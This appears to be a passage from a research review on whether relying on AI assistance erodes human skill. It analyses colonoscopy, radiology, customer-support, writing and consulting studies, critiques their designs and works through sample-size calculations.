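Four Polish centres began using detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling by comparing unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival, to give doctors time to get used to it.

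The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days when they worked without it.

The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from −10.5 to −1.6 points. It follows from the four counts. The standard error of the difference between two proportions is

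√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) = 0.0229,

or 2.29 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.5 points on either side of the difference, which is −6.05 before rounding.

This calculation treats every patient as an independent observation. It allows for luck in which patients happened to come, but not for anything that affected a whole centre at once. The results by centre, with the later figures worked out from the study's totals, differ a good deal:

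| Centre | Before AI | After, on days without AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Detection fell at all four centres, so the result is less likely to be a fluke of one clinic. But if each centre is treated as one independent observation, the interval for the average change widens to roughly −14 to +2 points. The five women performed about a quarter of the procedures but account for about 4 of the 6 points of the overall fall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

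Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean instead. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, even if nothing else changes. That could explain why the rate fell more at Centre 3 than at Centre 2, but not why the average fell, unless the months before the software arrived were unusually good everywhere.

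If the link between detection rates and later cancer also held for changes over time, a 6-point fall in detection would raise patients' cancer risk by about a fifth. The study shows no sign of harm that large. Advanced adenomas per procedure stayed the same, and doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. Those numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that any growths the doctors missed were mostly smaller ones.

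### Fewer adenomas even with the software on

On days with the software, the same doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. This was higher than the 22.4% on days without it but lower than the 28.4% before it was introduced. An earlier trial of the same product had found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised the original rate to 34%. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance, but the lack of the expected increase still needs an explanation.

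Two explanations fit the figures of Budzyń and colleagues exactly. The doctors may have lost skill, lowering their detection rate by 6 points, with the software making up 3 of them. Or something unrelated to skill may have lowered detection by 6 points across all procedures that winter, with the software adding 3. Data from centres that went without AI during the same months could have shown which explanation was right, but the study included no such centres.

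Patients in the later group were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost the same, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower after the software arrived. The researchers couldn't adjust well for patients' reasons for having a colonoscopy, because they didn't know the reason for 37% of patients.

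That gap matters because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres gave the free appointments to patients on their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may well have been less likely to have adenomas than patients seen promptly. Budzyń and colleagues list the suspension as a possible confounder.

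Among people with at least one adenoma, the average number found stayed at 1.9, which slightly favours a change in patients. If the doctors had become less observant, they should also have missed more second and third adenomas, lowering that average. But the margin of error is about a third of an adenoma in either direction, so this can't settle whether the patients or the doctors changed.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested workload as the cause in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. Doctors doing nearly twice as many colonoscopies, he said, might have been rushed or tired. But the figures count only diagnostic procedures, and the centres took on more of these when screening stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen by much less. Zhou points out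 that the study also didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

### Lost skill or a change of habit

Osmani also asked whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether the doctors had just changed their habits. This is a good question, especially since the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 procedures (47%) without AI in the later period. With that much practice, disuse is a poor explanation for any loss of skill. The pilots who forgot how to navigate by radio beacons, by contrast, had not used them for years.

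Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on the software may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking polyps. A bad habit could plausibly start this way, but the experiment measured eye movements with the AI on, so it doesn't show that the habit continues when the AI is off.

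Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling". If software reliably spots polyps, doctors may sensibly spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. They recommend regular practice with the AI off to preserve unaided detection. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI about half the time, so if their skill did decline, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

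In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. According to Healthcare in Europe (2025), the comment that the journal published with the study made a stronger claim, calling it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

The reply repeats a bolder suggestion from the paper, that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, the unassisted groups in those trials may have done unusually badly. This could be true, but Zhou notes that it depends on whether the doctors in those groups had been using AI, which nobody can tell without checking each trial.

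### Three years with AI in half the rooms

A hospital in Yokohama, Japan, ran a similar arrangement for much longer, with detection software in half of its colonoscopy rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. The same doctors worked in both kinds of room. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with AI to 2,356 similar patients from the rooms without it. An earlier conference report on the study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), gives adenoma detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

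To look for deskilling, the researchers tracked the doctors' unassisted colonoscopies with a cumulative sum, a running score that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when she doesn't. If she keeps finding adenomas in more than the acceptable share of patients, the score moves steadily to the good side of a line. They checked the score after every 50 colonoscopies. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived did better than the acceptable standard without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change, and neither group got worse.

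This counts against the Polish result, because these doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and did so for twelve times as long. But neither study included doctors who went without AI altogether. Over three years, doctors could improve for other reasons, which could hide a modest harm from the software. An editorial in *Endoscopy*, "Long-term learning and not deskilling", calls the study reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. The editorial also wrongly says that detection in Poland fell especially among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

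Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. They also point to high-grade adenomas, the kind closest to cancer, which they put at 4.6% in the rooms without AI and 3.0% in the rooms with it. These figures fit the published counts only if they are shares of all the growths found, and doctors found more small growths with AI, which lowers the percentage. The number of high-grade adenomas was nearly the same in the two equal groups of patients, at 79 without AI and 72 with it.

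In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, too large for anyone to need software to see them. They think it more likely that patients in the two sets of rooms differed in ways the matching didn't account for. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it weakens their evidence on skill, because if sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, doctors would have found more there without being any more skilful.

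### Norwegian doctors after the software was gone

The Polish and Japanese doctors were still using AI on other days or in other rooms. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when doctors in Norway stop using it. Thirteen doctors each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before getting the software, 100 with it, and 100 after giving it up, and together they did 5,013. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because they could calculate it without waiting for a laboratory to examine the tissue.

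| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors ended up 1.1 points below where they started. The calculation used for the Polish figures gives an interval of about −4.9 to +2.7 points, so a lasting loss of 6 points is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Three of the six doctors did better and three did worse.

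The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. They seemed to keep part of this gain, but the lasting part disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each procedure. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, which pushed up the group's overall rate. With so few procedures, it is also hard to tell whether those three had a lasting gain or a loss.

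Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, appearing while doctors use AI and fading after they stop. This would reconcile the Norwegian and Polish results, but so would the simpler possibility that the Polish doctors lost no skill. Yuichi Mori, one of Pedersen's coauthors, also worked on the Polish and Japanese studies.

The experienced Norwegians also had less reason to depend on AI. It didn't help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked using it. If they mostly ignored it, their performance would change little without it. Counting only polyps of 5 millimetres or more could also hide a loss of skill, because smaller ones are the easiest to miss.

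### Radiologists who reread their own scans

The clearest sign of a fall in skill followed by a recovery comes from radiology. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find nodules, small spots in the lungs that are sometimes early cancers. After they stopped using it, the radiologists reread 980 chest scans, with each scan going to the radiologist who had reported it before AI arrived. They read all the scans again after three months without AI.

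| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original report, before AI | 370 of 980 (37.8%) |
| After about 26 months of using AI | 260 of 980 (26.5%) |
| After three more months without AI | 423 of 980 (43.2%) |

Using the same scans removes the main problem with the Polish study, because the patients can't have changed. The radiologists reported nodules in 110 fewer scans, then in 163 more, and chance can't explain changes this large. Most of the difference came from nodules no larger than 5 millimetres.

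Memory is unlikely to explain the fall. More than two years had passed since the original reports, and anyone who remembered finding a nodule would have been more likely to report it again. Memory is a bigger concern in the last reading, which came only three months after the one before, but each radiologist had on average more than 300 scans to remember. Practice seems more likely to have affected that reading, because the radiologists had already searched all of these scans once for the study. They may also have guessed that the researchers were interested in missed nodules.

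The last result is too high to be explained by recovered skill alone. If three months without AI had only restored the radiologists' skill, they should have returned to about 37.8%, but they went 5.4 points higher. Rereading the scans for a study may have made them more careful than they had been in a busy clinic.

The original reports also came from normal clinical work, whereas the radiologists reread the scans without information about the patient. This difference could explain part of the fall, but not the later rise, because the conditions for both rereadings were the same. A control group of radiologists who had never used AI, rereading their own old scans twice, would have shown how much reports change for reasons other than AI use.

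The researchers also had no independent record of which nodules were real, so they couldn't tell whether a radiologist who reported fewer tiny spots was missing nodules or raising fewer false alarms. After two years of using software that marked nodules for them, the three radiologists may have stopped reporting the smallest ones, even if they could still see them just as well. The number of scans with reported nodules fell and then more than recovered, but the study doesn't show whether accuracy did too.

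Even so, three months of ordinary work without AI seems to have undone whatever had changed. That makes a change of habit or attention more likely than a deep loss of skill. Wu, Xiang and colleagues warn of a "vulnerability window" when AI suddenly becomes unavailable and radiologists may miss small nodules they would have reported before they used it. The residents in the chest X-ray experiment showed no clear disadvantage after losing their software, but they had used it for only 200 images.

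### More than one study

Sánchez's review understates the direct evidence on deskilling, because he found only the Polish study. The Japanese, lung-nodule and Norwegian studies were already out when he last searched, in August 2026, and his criteria allowed for studies of unassisted performance after exposure to AI. The Japanese researchers' reply to Henry and East also cites two other relevant colonoscopy studies from 2025. Another 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, called the research inconsistent and included a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

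The omission makes the evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy look stronger than it is, because both of the missing colonoscopy studies described here found no decline. It also leaves out the best hint that a decline can reverse, which comes from only three radiologists.

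## Office workers during outages and in follow-up tests

Customer-support agents at a large American software company lost their AI without warning whenever the system crashed, whereas the Polish and Japanese doctors worked without AI on certain days or in certain rooms. Each crash was an accidental withdrawal test, because the agents kept serving real customers, with bonuses at stake, but without the AI's suggestions. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used these outages to test whether agents had learned anything from the AI.

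### When the suggestions stopped

The study covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. The AI, a version of GPT-3, suggested replies that agents could send, change or ignore. It was trained on the company's past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents, so it mostly passed on what good colleagues already did and was not superhuman. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour with it, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing.

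To estimate the AI's effect, the researchers treated each agent's monthly performance as a sum:

performance = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of time in the job + β × AI + random variation,

where AI is 1 once the agent has access and 0 before. The number β is the improvement left over after allowing for talent, experience and anything that changed for everyone that month. On average it came to 15% more issues resolved per hour. For the outages, the researchers looked at the length of individual chats. They kept the chats from before agents had AI and, from the later period, only those during large outages.

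When the AI was working, chats became 10% to 15% shorter almost immediately, saving 4 to 6 minutes on a typical 40-minute chat. During outages, they were 15% to 25% shorter than before agents had AI, though these estimates are noisy. Agents who lost the AI after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were clearly faster, as we would expect if they were learning gradually.

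The figures suggest that agents worked faster with the AI down than with it running, probably because outages fell on unusual chats. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system in the morning. If simpler questions come in at such times, or if agents hurry because a queue is building, chats will be shorter even if nobody has become more skilful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that outages were not necessarily random. They also couldn't tell whether an individual chat had solved the customer's problem, so some of the short chats may have failed to do so. And because a crash often didn't affect agents who had already logged in, some of the "outage" chats may have had AI help.

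Comparing two groups of agents partly addresses this problem. Agents who had followed many of the AI's suggestions in their first month became much faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored it did not, even after months of access. Both groups presumably experienced much the same outages, so easy questions on those days should have helped both. Agents chose how much to follow the AI, however, and those who tried its suggestions may have been keener to improve in general. The comparison still makes some real learning likely. The annoyance at losing a tool that Riva and colleagues warn about would, if anything, have hidden that learning.

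The agents who copied the AI most also learned the most, while chess students who kept asking for the best move learned less. One difference is that the agents still did some of their work alone. Even on normal days, the AI made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions it made. They also saw at once how a customer reacted to a new phrase or question. Before the AI was introduced, their coaching was a short weekly session in which a manager might say only that their chats took too long.

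A randomised trial with planned outages would settle much of this question. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment that Alibaba has already run with a similar assistant. The assistant made agents faster and raised customers' ratings, but the experiment did not examine long-run learning or deskilling.

### Questions about a case the AI had just solved

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 1,174 Argentine adults access to an assistant running on GPT-4.1. All participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. Straight afterwards, everyone answered three questions without the assistant. One asked for the cause of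 the problem again, and the other two were multiple-choice questions about a chart and a fact from the report. Pay depended on both the task and the questions.

| Effect of AI access, in standard deviations | Email, with AI | Questions, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated participants | +1.24 | +0.17 |
| More educated participants | +0.83 | +0.07 |

People in the less educated group had completed less than half of a degree, if they had started one. Their gain on the later questions is only just statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.34. The more educated group's gain and the difference between the groups could both be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that less educated people keep more. It does provide decent evidence against harm, because a loss of more than about 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely in either group, whereas the Turkish pupils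 who practised mathematics with plain GPT-4 lost about 0.2.

However, the questions were about the same case. Someone who has just read the AI's diagnosis can repeat it five minutes later without being any better at diagnosing the next problem. The results look like recall, because the whole gain came from the question about the cause and none came from the multiple-choice questions. Cruces and colleagues therefore avoid the word "learning" and say that gains "carry over".

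The gain is small even for a memory effect. AI raised the share of less educated participants who found the cause from 50% to 84%. If they had all remembered what they submitted, their scores on the later questions should have risen by much more than 0.17. Many apparently couldn't restate a correct diagnosis they had sent their boss a few minutes earlier.

Among participants who got a lot of help from the AI, the slower half remembered more. They scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later questions than the faster half, although both halves wrote equally good emails. Participants set their own pace, so this may only show that careful people spent longer on the emails and also took more care with the questions.

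### Cover letters

Testing whether people have learned a skill requires giving them a new problem, as Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did in *Coach not crutch*. They recruited 2,238 people online, had them improve a badly written cover letter, and taught them five principles of clear professional writing, such as "Less is more". They then randomly assigned participants to practise on a second letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles, to practise alone, or to skip practice. Afterwards, everyone improved a new letter without AI, for a bonus, and 87% did the same with another letter a day later.

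A second experiment with 2,003 people replaced the group that skipped practice with a group that only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten. This table gives each group's lead over people who practised alone.

| Lead over practising alone (d) | Same day | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with AI, first experiment | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Practised with AI, second experiment | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Only saw an AI-written example | 0.37 | 0.32 |

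With the tool, participants in the first experiment were one standard deviation ahead of people working alone. They kept more than a third of that lead without it, although they had typed far less during practice. In a separate survey, 65% of people had predicted the opposite result.

The people who practised alone were a weak comparison group, because a day later they did no better than people who had skipped practice (d = 0.05). Rewriting a letter alone for four minutes seems to teach almost nothing, so the AI users missed very little learning by leaving the rewriting to the AI. In the chess trial, by contrast, people learned a good deal by practising without the answer button.

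The scores may also exaggerate the benefit, because GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, much as Go engines graded players who had studied with engines. So Lira and colleagues also asked people which of two letters was more likely to win an interview. Letters by participants who had practised with AI won 54% of these comparisons, against 50% for those who had practised alone, a real but modest advantage.

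The choice of judge mattered even more in another experiment, which compared the AI with 49 professional editors who had an average of 25 years' experience. GPT-4o rated letters by people who had practised with AI higher than letters by people who had received comments and a rewritten letter from an editor (d = 0.20). The human judges had no preference, choosing one group's letters 51% of the time. The AI was probably about as good a teacher as the editors for this task, and far cheaper.

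The most useful result is that people who only saw an example learned as much as people who practised with the AI. They did so without writing anything during practice, and in about three minutes less than people who practised alone. So for cover letters, Lira and colleagues found support for the idea that good examples teach. But they point out that participants used the tool only once and knew that a paid test without AI was coming. An office worker with a deadline has less reason to study what the AI wrote.

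### Consultants doing data science

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group work that most of them didn't know how to do. More than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics. In spring 2024, 487 of them each completed two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning data with Python, finding mistakes in a statistical analysis, and predicting football results. One group had GPT-4 and some training in using it. The control group was trained to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers designed the tasks so that GPT-4 could help people do them but would get them wrong on its own.

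The consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. In coding, they were 14 points behind the company's data scientists. Everyone then answered five questions without ChatGPT, such as how to filter rows of data in Python. The GPT-4 group did no better than the control group, even on questions related to the tasks they had just done.

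Wiles and colleagues go too far in concluding that the consultants retained little or no knowledge, because nobody had asked them these questions beforehand. Both groups may have learned something, or neither may have. People who had struggled through the same tasks with Stack Overflow knew no more at the end than the consultants did, so the consultants didn't lose anything compared with practice. The researchers also didn't test whether a consultant could clean another set of data alone, which five quiz questions can't show.

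The consultants who had used ChatGPT overestimated what it could do more than the control group did. When shown four problems it couldn't solve, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

### What an example can teach

Perhaps people learn from an AI's work only when they already understand the kind of work it is doing. Almost anyone can compare two cover letters and see why one is better. A support agent knows the product and can recognise a good reply. But a consultant who has never coded can't tell why a line of Python is there. Developers who used AI with an unfamiliar software library also learned less about it than those who didn't.

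This is a hypothesis, because these studies differ in many ways besides how familiar the work was. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) briefly describes the closest thing to a test, an experiment by Autor and colleagues. In it, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones.

Two other results don't fit. Liu and colleagues found that adults solved fewer fraction problems after using AI, though adults surely know fractions better than patent law. In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes found gains on unfamiliar material. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it, with or without AI. On tests without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher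 the same day and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays without AI at the second session.

Contractor and Reyes report that the gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write the essay. But only 9% of the AI users, about seven people, were in the second group, and they had chosen to use it that way.

Lira and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which fits these two results better. A finished cover letter shows everything that makes it good, from the short sentences to the layout, whereas the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to reach it. A chatbot's explanation of gene editing also contains the knowledge that the test measures. This explanation fits the programmers less well, because code does show how it works, but only to someone who reads it closely, and people in a hurry may not.

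An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving consultants and data scientists the same problem. Half of each group would see the AI's code and the other half only its result, and then everyone would try to solve a new problem alone. If learning depends on familiarity, the data scientists should learn more from the code than the consultants do. If seeing the method is enough, both groups should learn from it.

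## What each study design can and cannot show

An experiment like that would show whether familiarity helps people learn from an AI's work, but not whether the learning lasts, unless the researchers tested people again later. Research on AI and skill uses six main designs, and each leaves a different question unanswered. The last column of the table shows whether a design compares people's unaided skill with their own past skill or with what practice alone would have taught them.

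| Design and examples | Practice control | Did people choose to use AI? | When the unaided test came | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after records (Go professionals, Polish colonoscopies) | None | Go players did; Polish centres decided for their doctors | Months or years after AI arrived, with AI still in use at other times | Own past |
| Staggered arrival (early chess computers, South Korean conscripts) | People without access yet | Circumstances decided access; people decided how much to use it | In ordinary games over months or years | Practice alone, if the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel |
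| Voluntary use on a platform (Lichess, Codeforces) | Only people who chose not to use AI | Yes | In later games or contests, with AI still available in between | Own past; practice alone only after a convincing correction for motivation |
| One-session removal (fractions, the Trio library) | Usually | Chance decided access; people decided how to use it | Within minutes | Practice alone; own past too, if there was a pretest |
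| Trials lasting weeks (chess clubs, breast ultrasound) | Sometimes | Chance decided access; people often decided how to use it | At the end, and occasionally weeks later | Both, given a pretest and a practice control |
| Outages (customer support) | At best, colleagues without access yet | The employer decided access; agents decided how much to follow the AI | Without warning, after weeks or months of use | Own past |

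The designs with the most realistic use of AI have the weakest controls. Studies of records and outages cover skilled people who have relied on AI for months, but their results also reflect everything else that changed. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that a system change or a run of difficult tasks can cause both an outage and poor work during it. They recommend giving a tool to teams one after another in random order, so the teams still waiting serve as a control for practice.

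Even randomised trials often can't measure lasting effects on skill. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people. Only 51 dealt with how people's decisions change as they keep using the algorithm. A common design randomises each decision, so a doctor might have AI for one patient and not for the next. If using AI has changed her skill, her unassisted decisions don't show how she would have done if she had never used it.

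Wang and Baiocchi define a "skilling effect" that avoids this problem:

skilling effect at time t = average result at t of people who had AI until then and have just lost it − average result at t of people who have never had it.

They read a negative value as deskilling, but it could equally be never-skilling, and researchers need a pretest to tell the two apart.

One proposed trial has four groups: people who always have AI, people who never do, people who start using it at staggered dates, and people who have it from the beginning and stop at staggered dates. This design works well for large workplaces, but each estimate is based only on the people who lose AI at one particular date, and only on their first decision afterwards, when annoyance is most likely to affect them. Since these people then continue without AI, researchers could also use their later decisions as a delayed test.

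### How many people a study needs

Small studies miss modest effects. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For d = 0.2, n is about 390. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so d = 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group.

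It makes sense to plan a study to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. That is about the size of the loss in the Turkish mathematics trial, and of the average gain (0.19) that Contractor and Reyes found when they pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning. They also cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education in which the median effect was 0.10. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* recommends planning for effects between 0.1 and 0.2, and cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% met minimum requirements for power. The Trio trial had 26 people per group, which gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.78 or more.

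For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a doctor finds an adenoma, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. Detecting a fall from 28% to 25% takes

7.85 × (0.2016 + 0.1875) / 0.03² ≈ 3,400 procedures per group.

The Polish study compared 795 procedures with 648. A study of that size has about a one in four chance of detecting a 3-point fall. The measured fall would have to be at least 4.6 points to be statistically significant, so if the true fall were 3 points, any significant fall would overstate it by at least half.

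These figures assume that every procedure is independent, but one doctor's results resemble each other because some doctors find more adenomas than others. If each doctor performs m procedures, researchers need to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between doctors. If doctors' true detection rates have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, ρ is about 0.02. With 100 procedures per doctor, the requirement roughly triples, to about 10,100 procedures by 101 doctors in each group. More procedures per doctor can't make up for having too few doctors. At this value of ρ, a study would need at least 68 doctors per group, however many colonoscopies each performed.

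Comparing the same doctors before and after AI was introduced removes the effect of stable differences between them, so the study can be smaller. But some doctors will improve or decline for reasons unrelated to AI, and with only 19 doctors, a few such changes can shift the average.

A study needs at least as many people to show that AI does no harm as to show that it does. Researchers must choose in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, and show that the range of plausible differences lies entirely within that limit. For a limit of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, this takes about 430 people per group, even if the true difference is zero. Trattner describes a study that randomly assigned 552 adults to three ways of practising fact-checking. About eight days later, 474 of them returned. The study compared two AI interfaces, but could neither establish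 a difference between them nor rule out one of 5 percentage points.

### Time, motivation, changing models and remembered answers

Researchers can give the AI group and the control group equal time or an equal number of tasks, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose an exercise takes three minutes alone and adds one point of skill, but takes two minutes with AI and adds 0.7 points. After 20 exercises each, the people working alone lead by 20 points to 14. After an hour each, the AI users have done 30 exercises and lead by 21 points to 20. A teacher deciding whether to allow AI for a fixed homework assignment would want the equal-task comparison, while one planning an hour's lesson would want equal time. Contractor and Reyes capped study time for both groups to measure how much students learned in a given period. Outside an experiment, people may stop once the AI has finished the work,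 so researchers should also record how long people study when nobody sets the time.

Motivation is hardest to separate from skill just after the AI is removed. Paying for correct answers helps, as does giving the control group something to lose, which Liu and colleagues tried. Tiredness can also be confused with a lack of skill. In Trattner's study, participants practiced, then judged four claims with AI and four without it. Their accuracy without AI was 19 points lower in one group and 28 points lower in the other, but some of that drop could be tiredness, because the unaided claims always came last. He recommends randomizing when the AI is available. A delayed test helps more, and supervision matters too. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the rules of the same-day test, and excluding those who admitted it cut the estimated gain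 from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. The test a week later had no known violations.

The AI may also change during a long study. If a company updates its chatbot halfway through a school year, a difference between the autumn and spring results could come from the new model or from longer use. Researchers can keep the old version running, but their results may then describe a product that nobody still uses. Staggering the start dates partly separates the effect of the update from that of longer use, because the update then reaches some people in their first month and others in their sixth.

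People's use changes even when the AI stays the same. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models how users revise their trust as

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + correct answers seen) / (κ + all answers seen),

where κ is the number of observed answers that the original statement is worth. If a user hears that an AI is right 80% of the time, κ is 10, and she then sees 40 correct answers in a row, her estimate rises to (8 + 40) / 50 = 96%. In the model, she then checks the AI's work less often and learns less from each task. Trattner has only simulated this, but it is a good reason not to assume that the first week of a study represents the sixth month.

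Tests can also reward people for remembering an answer. In Trattner's example, students judge a claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, but the only trial studied trained athletes. A student who remembers the verdict of "insufficient evidence" will pass a test that repeats the claim. The test needs a new topic, such as a reading app tested on children but advertised to adults, to identify students who have learned to ask whether a study tested the kind of people the claim is about. Trattner also proposes asking which change to the evidence would alter the verdict, because nobody can answer that by repeating the verdict.

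Some tests of "learning" let students use AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) includes two programming courses, studied by Sun and colleagues and by Abdulla and colleagues, in which students could use AI in the exam. Those exams measure assisted performance, so averaging them with unaided exams mixes learned skill with borrowed skill.

### If the AI is always available

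Unaided skill may be the wrong thing to measure if people will always have AI. A calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic, as Trattner acknowledges. An employer who wants good cover letters has little reason to care how well her staff write without AI if they will still have it tomorrow. This objection holds for many tasks, and it gets stronger as AI gets better. But people need some skills in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that people who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, even if software can do the sums.

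Outages are the most obvious reason to keep people in practice, but they justify less practice than one might expect. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that check work with both people and an automated checker, and choose how much practice to give their staff. With a weak checker, the organisation kept its staff in practice and caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. With a strong checker, it stopped routine practice and caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked and 21.5% when it first failed. Averaged over working periods and interruptions, the organisation with the strong checker still missed fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0%.

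By this reasoning, unaided skill is worth maintaining mainly where a single bad failure is intolerable and the work can't wait until the AI is available again. Retraining after a failure would come too late. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they need to begin an outage with 1 / 0.9³ = 1.37 times the minimum skill required. Some regulators already require practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status.

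Even an AI that never goes down can make mistakes, and somebody has to notice them. For everyday work, this is a better reply than pointing to outages, which are rare. A person must also judge when to overrule the AI, and overruling it can do harm. Riva and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were already better than the AI. A chess player who overrules a superhuman engine will usually be wrong. Overruling is more useful outside the conditions in which an AI beats people, if the person can recognise when that is the case.

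### Checking as a separate skill

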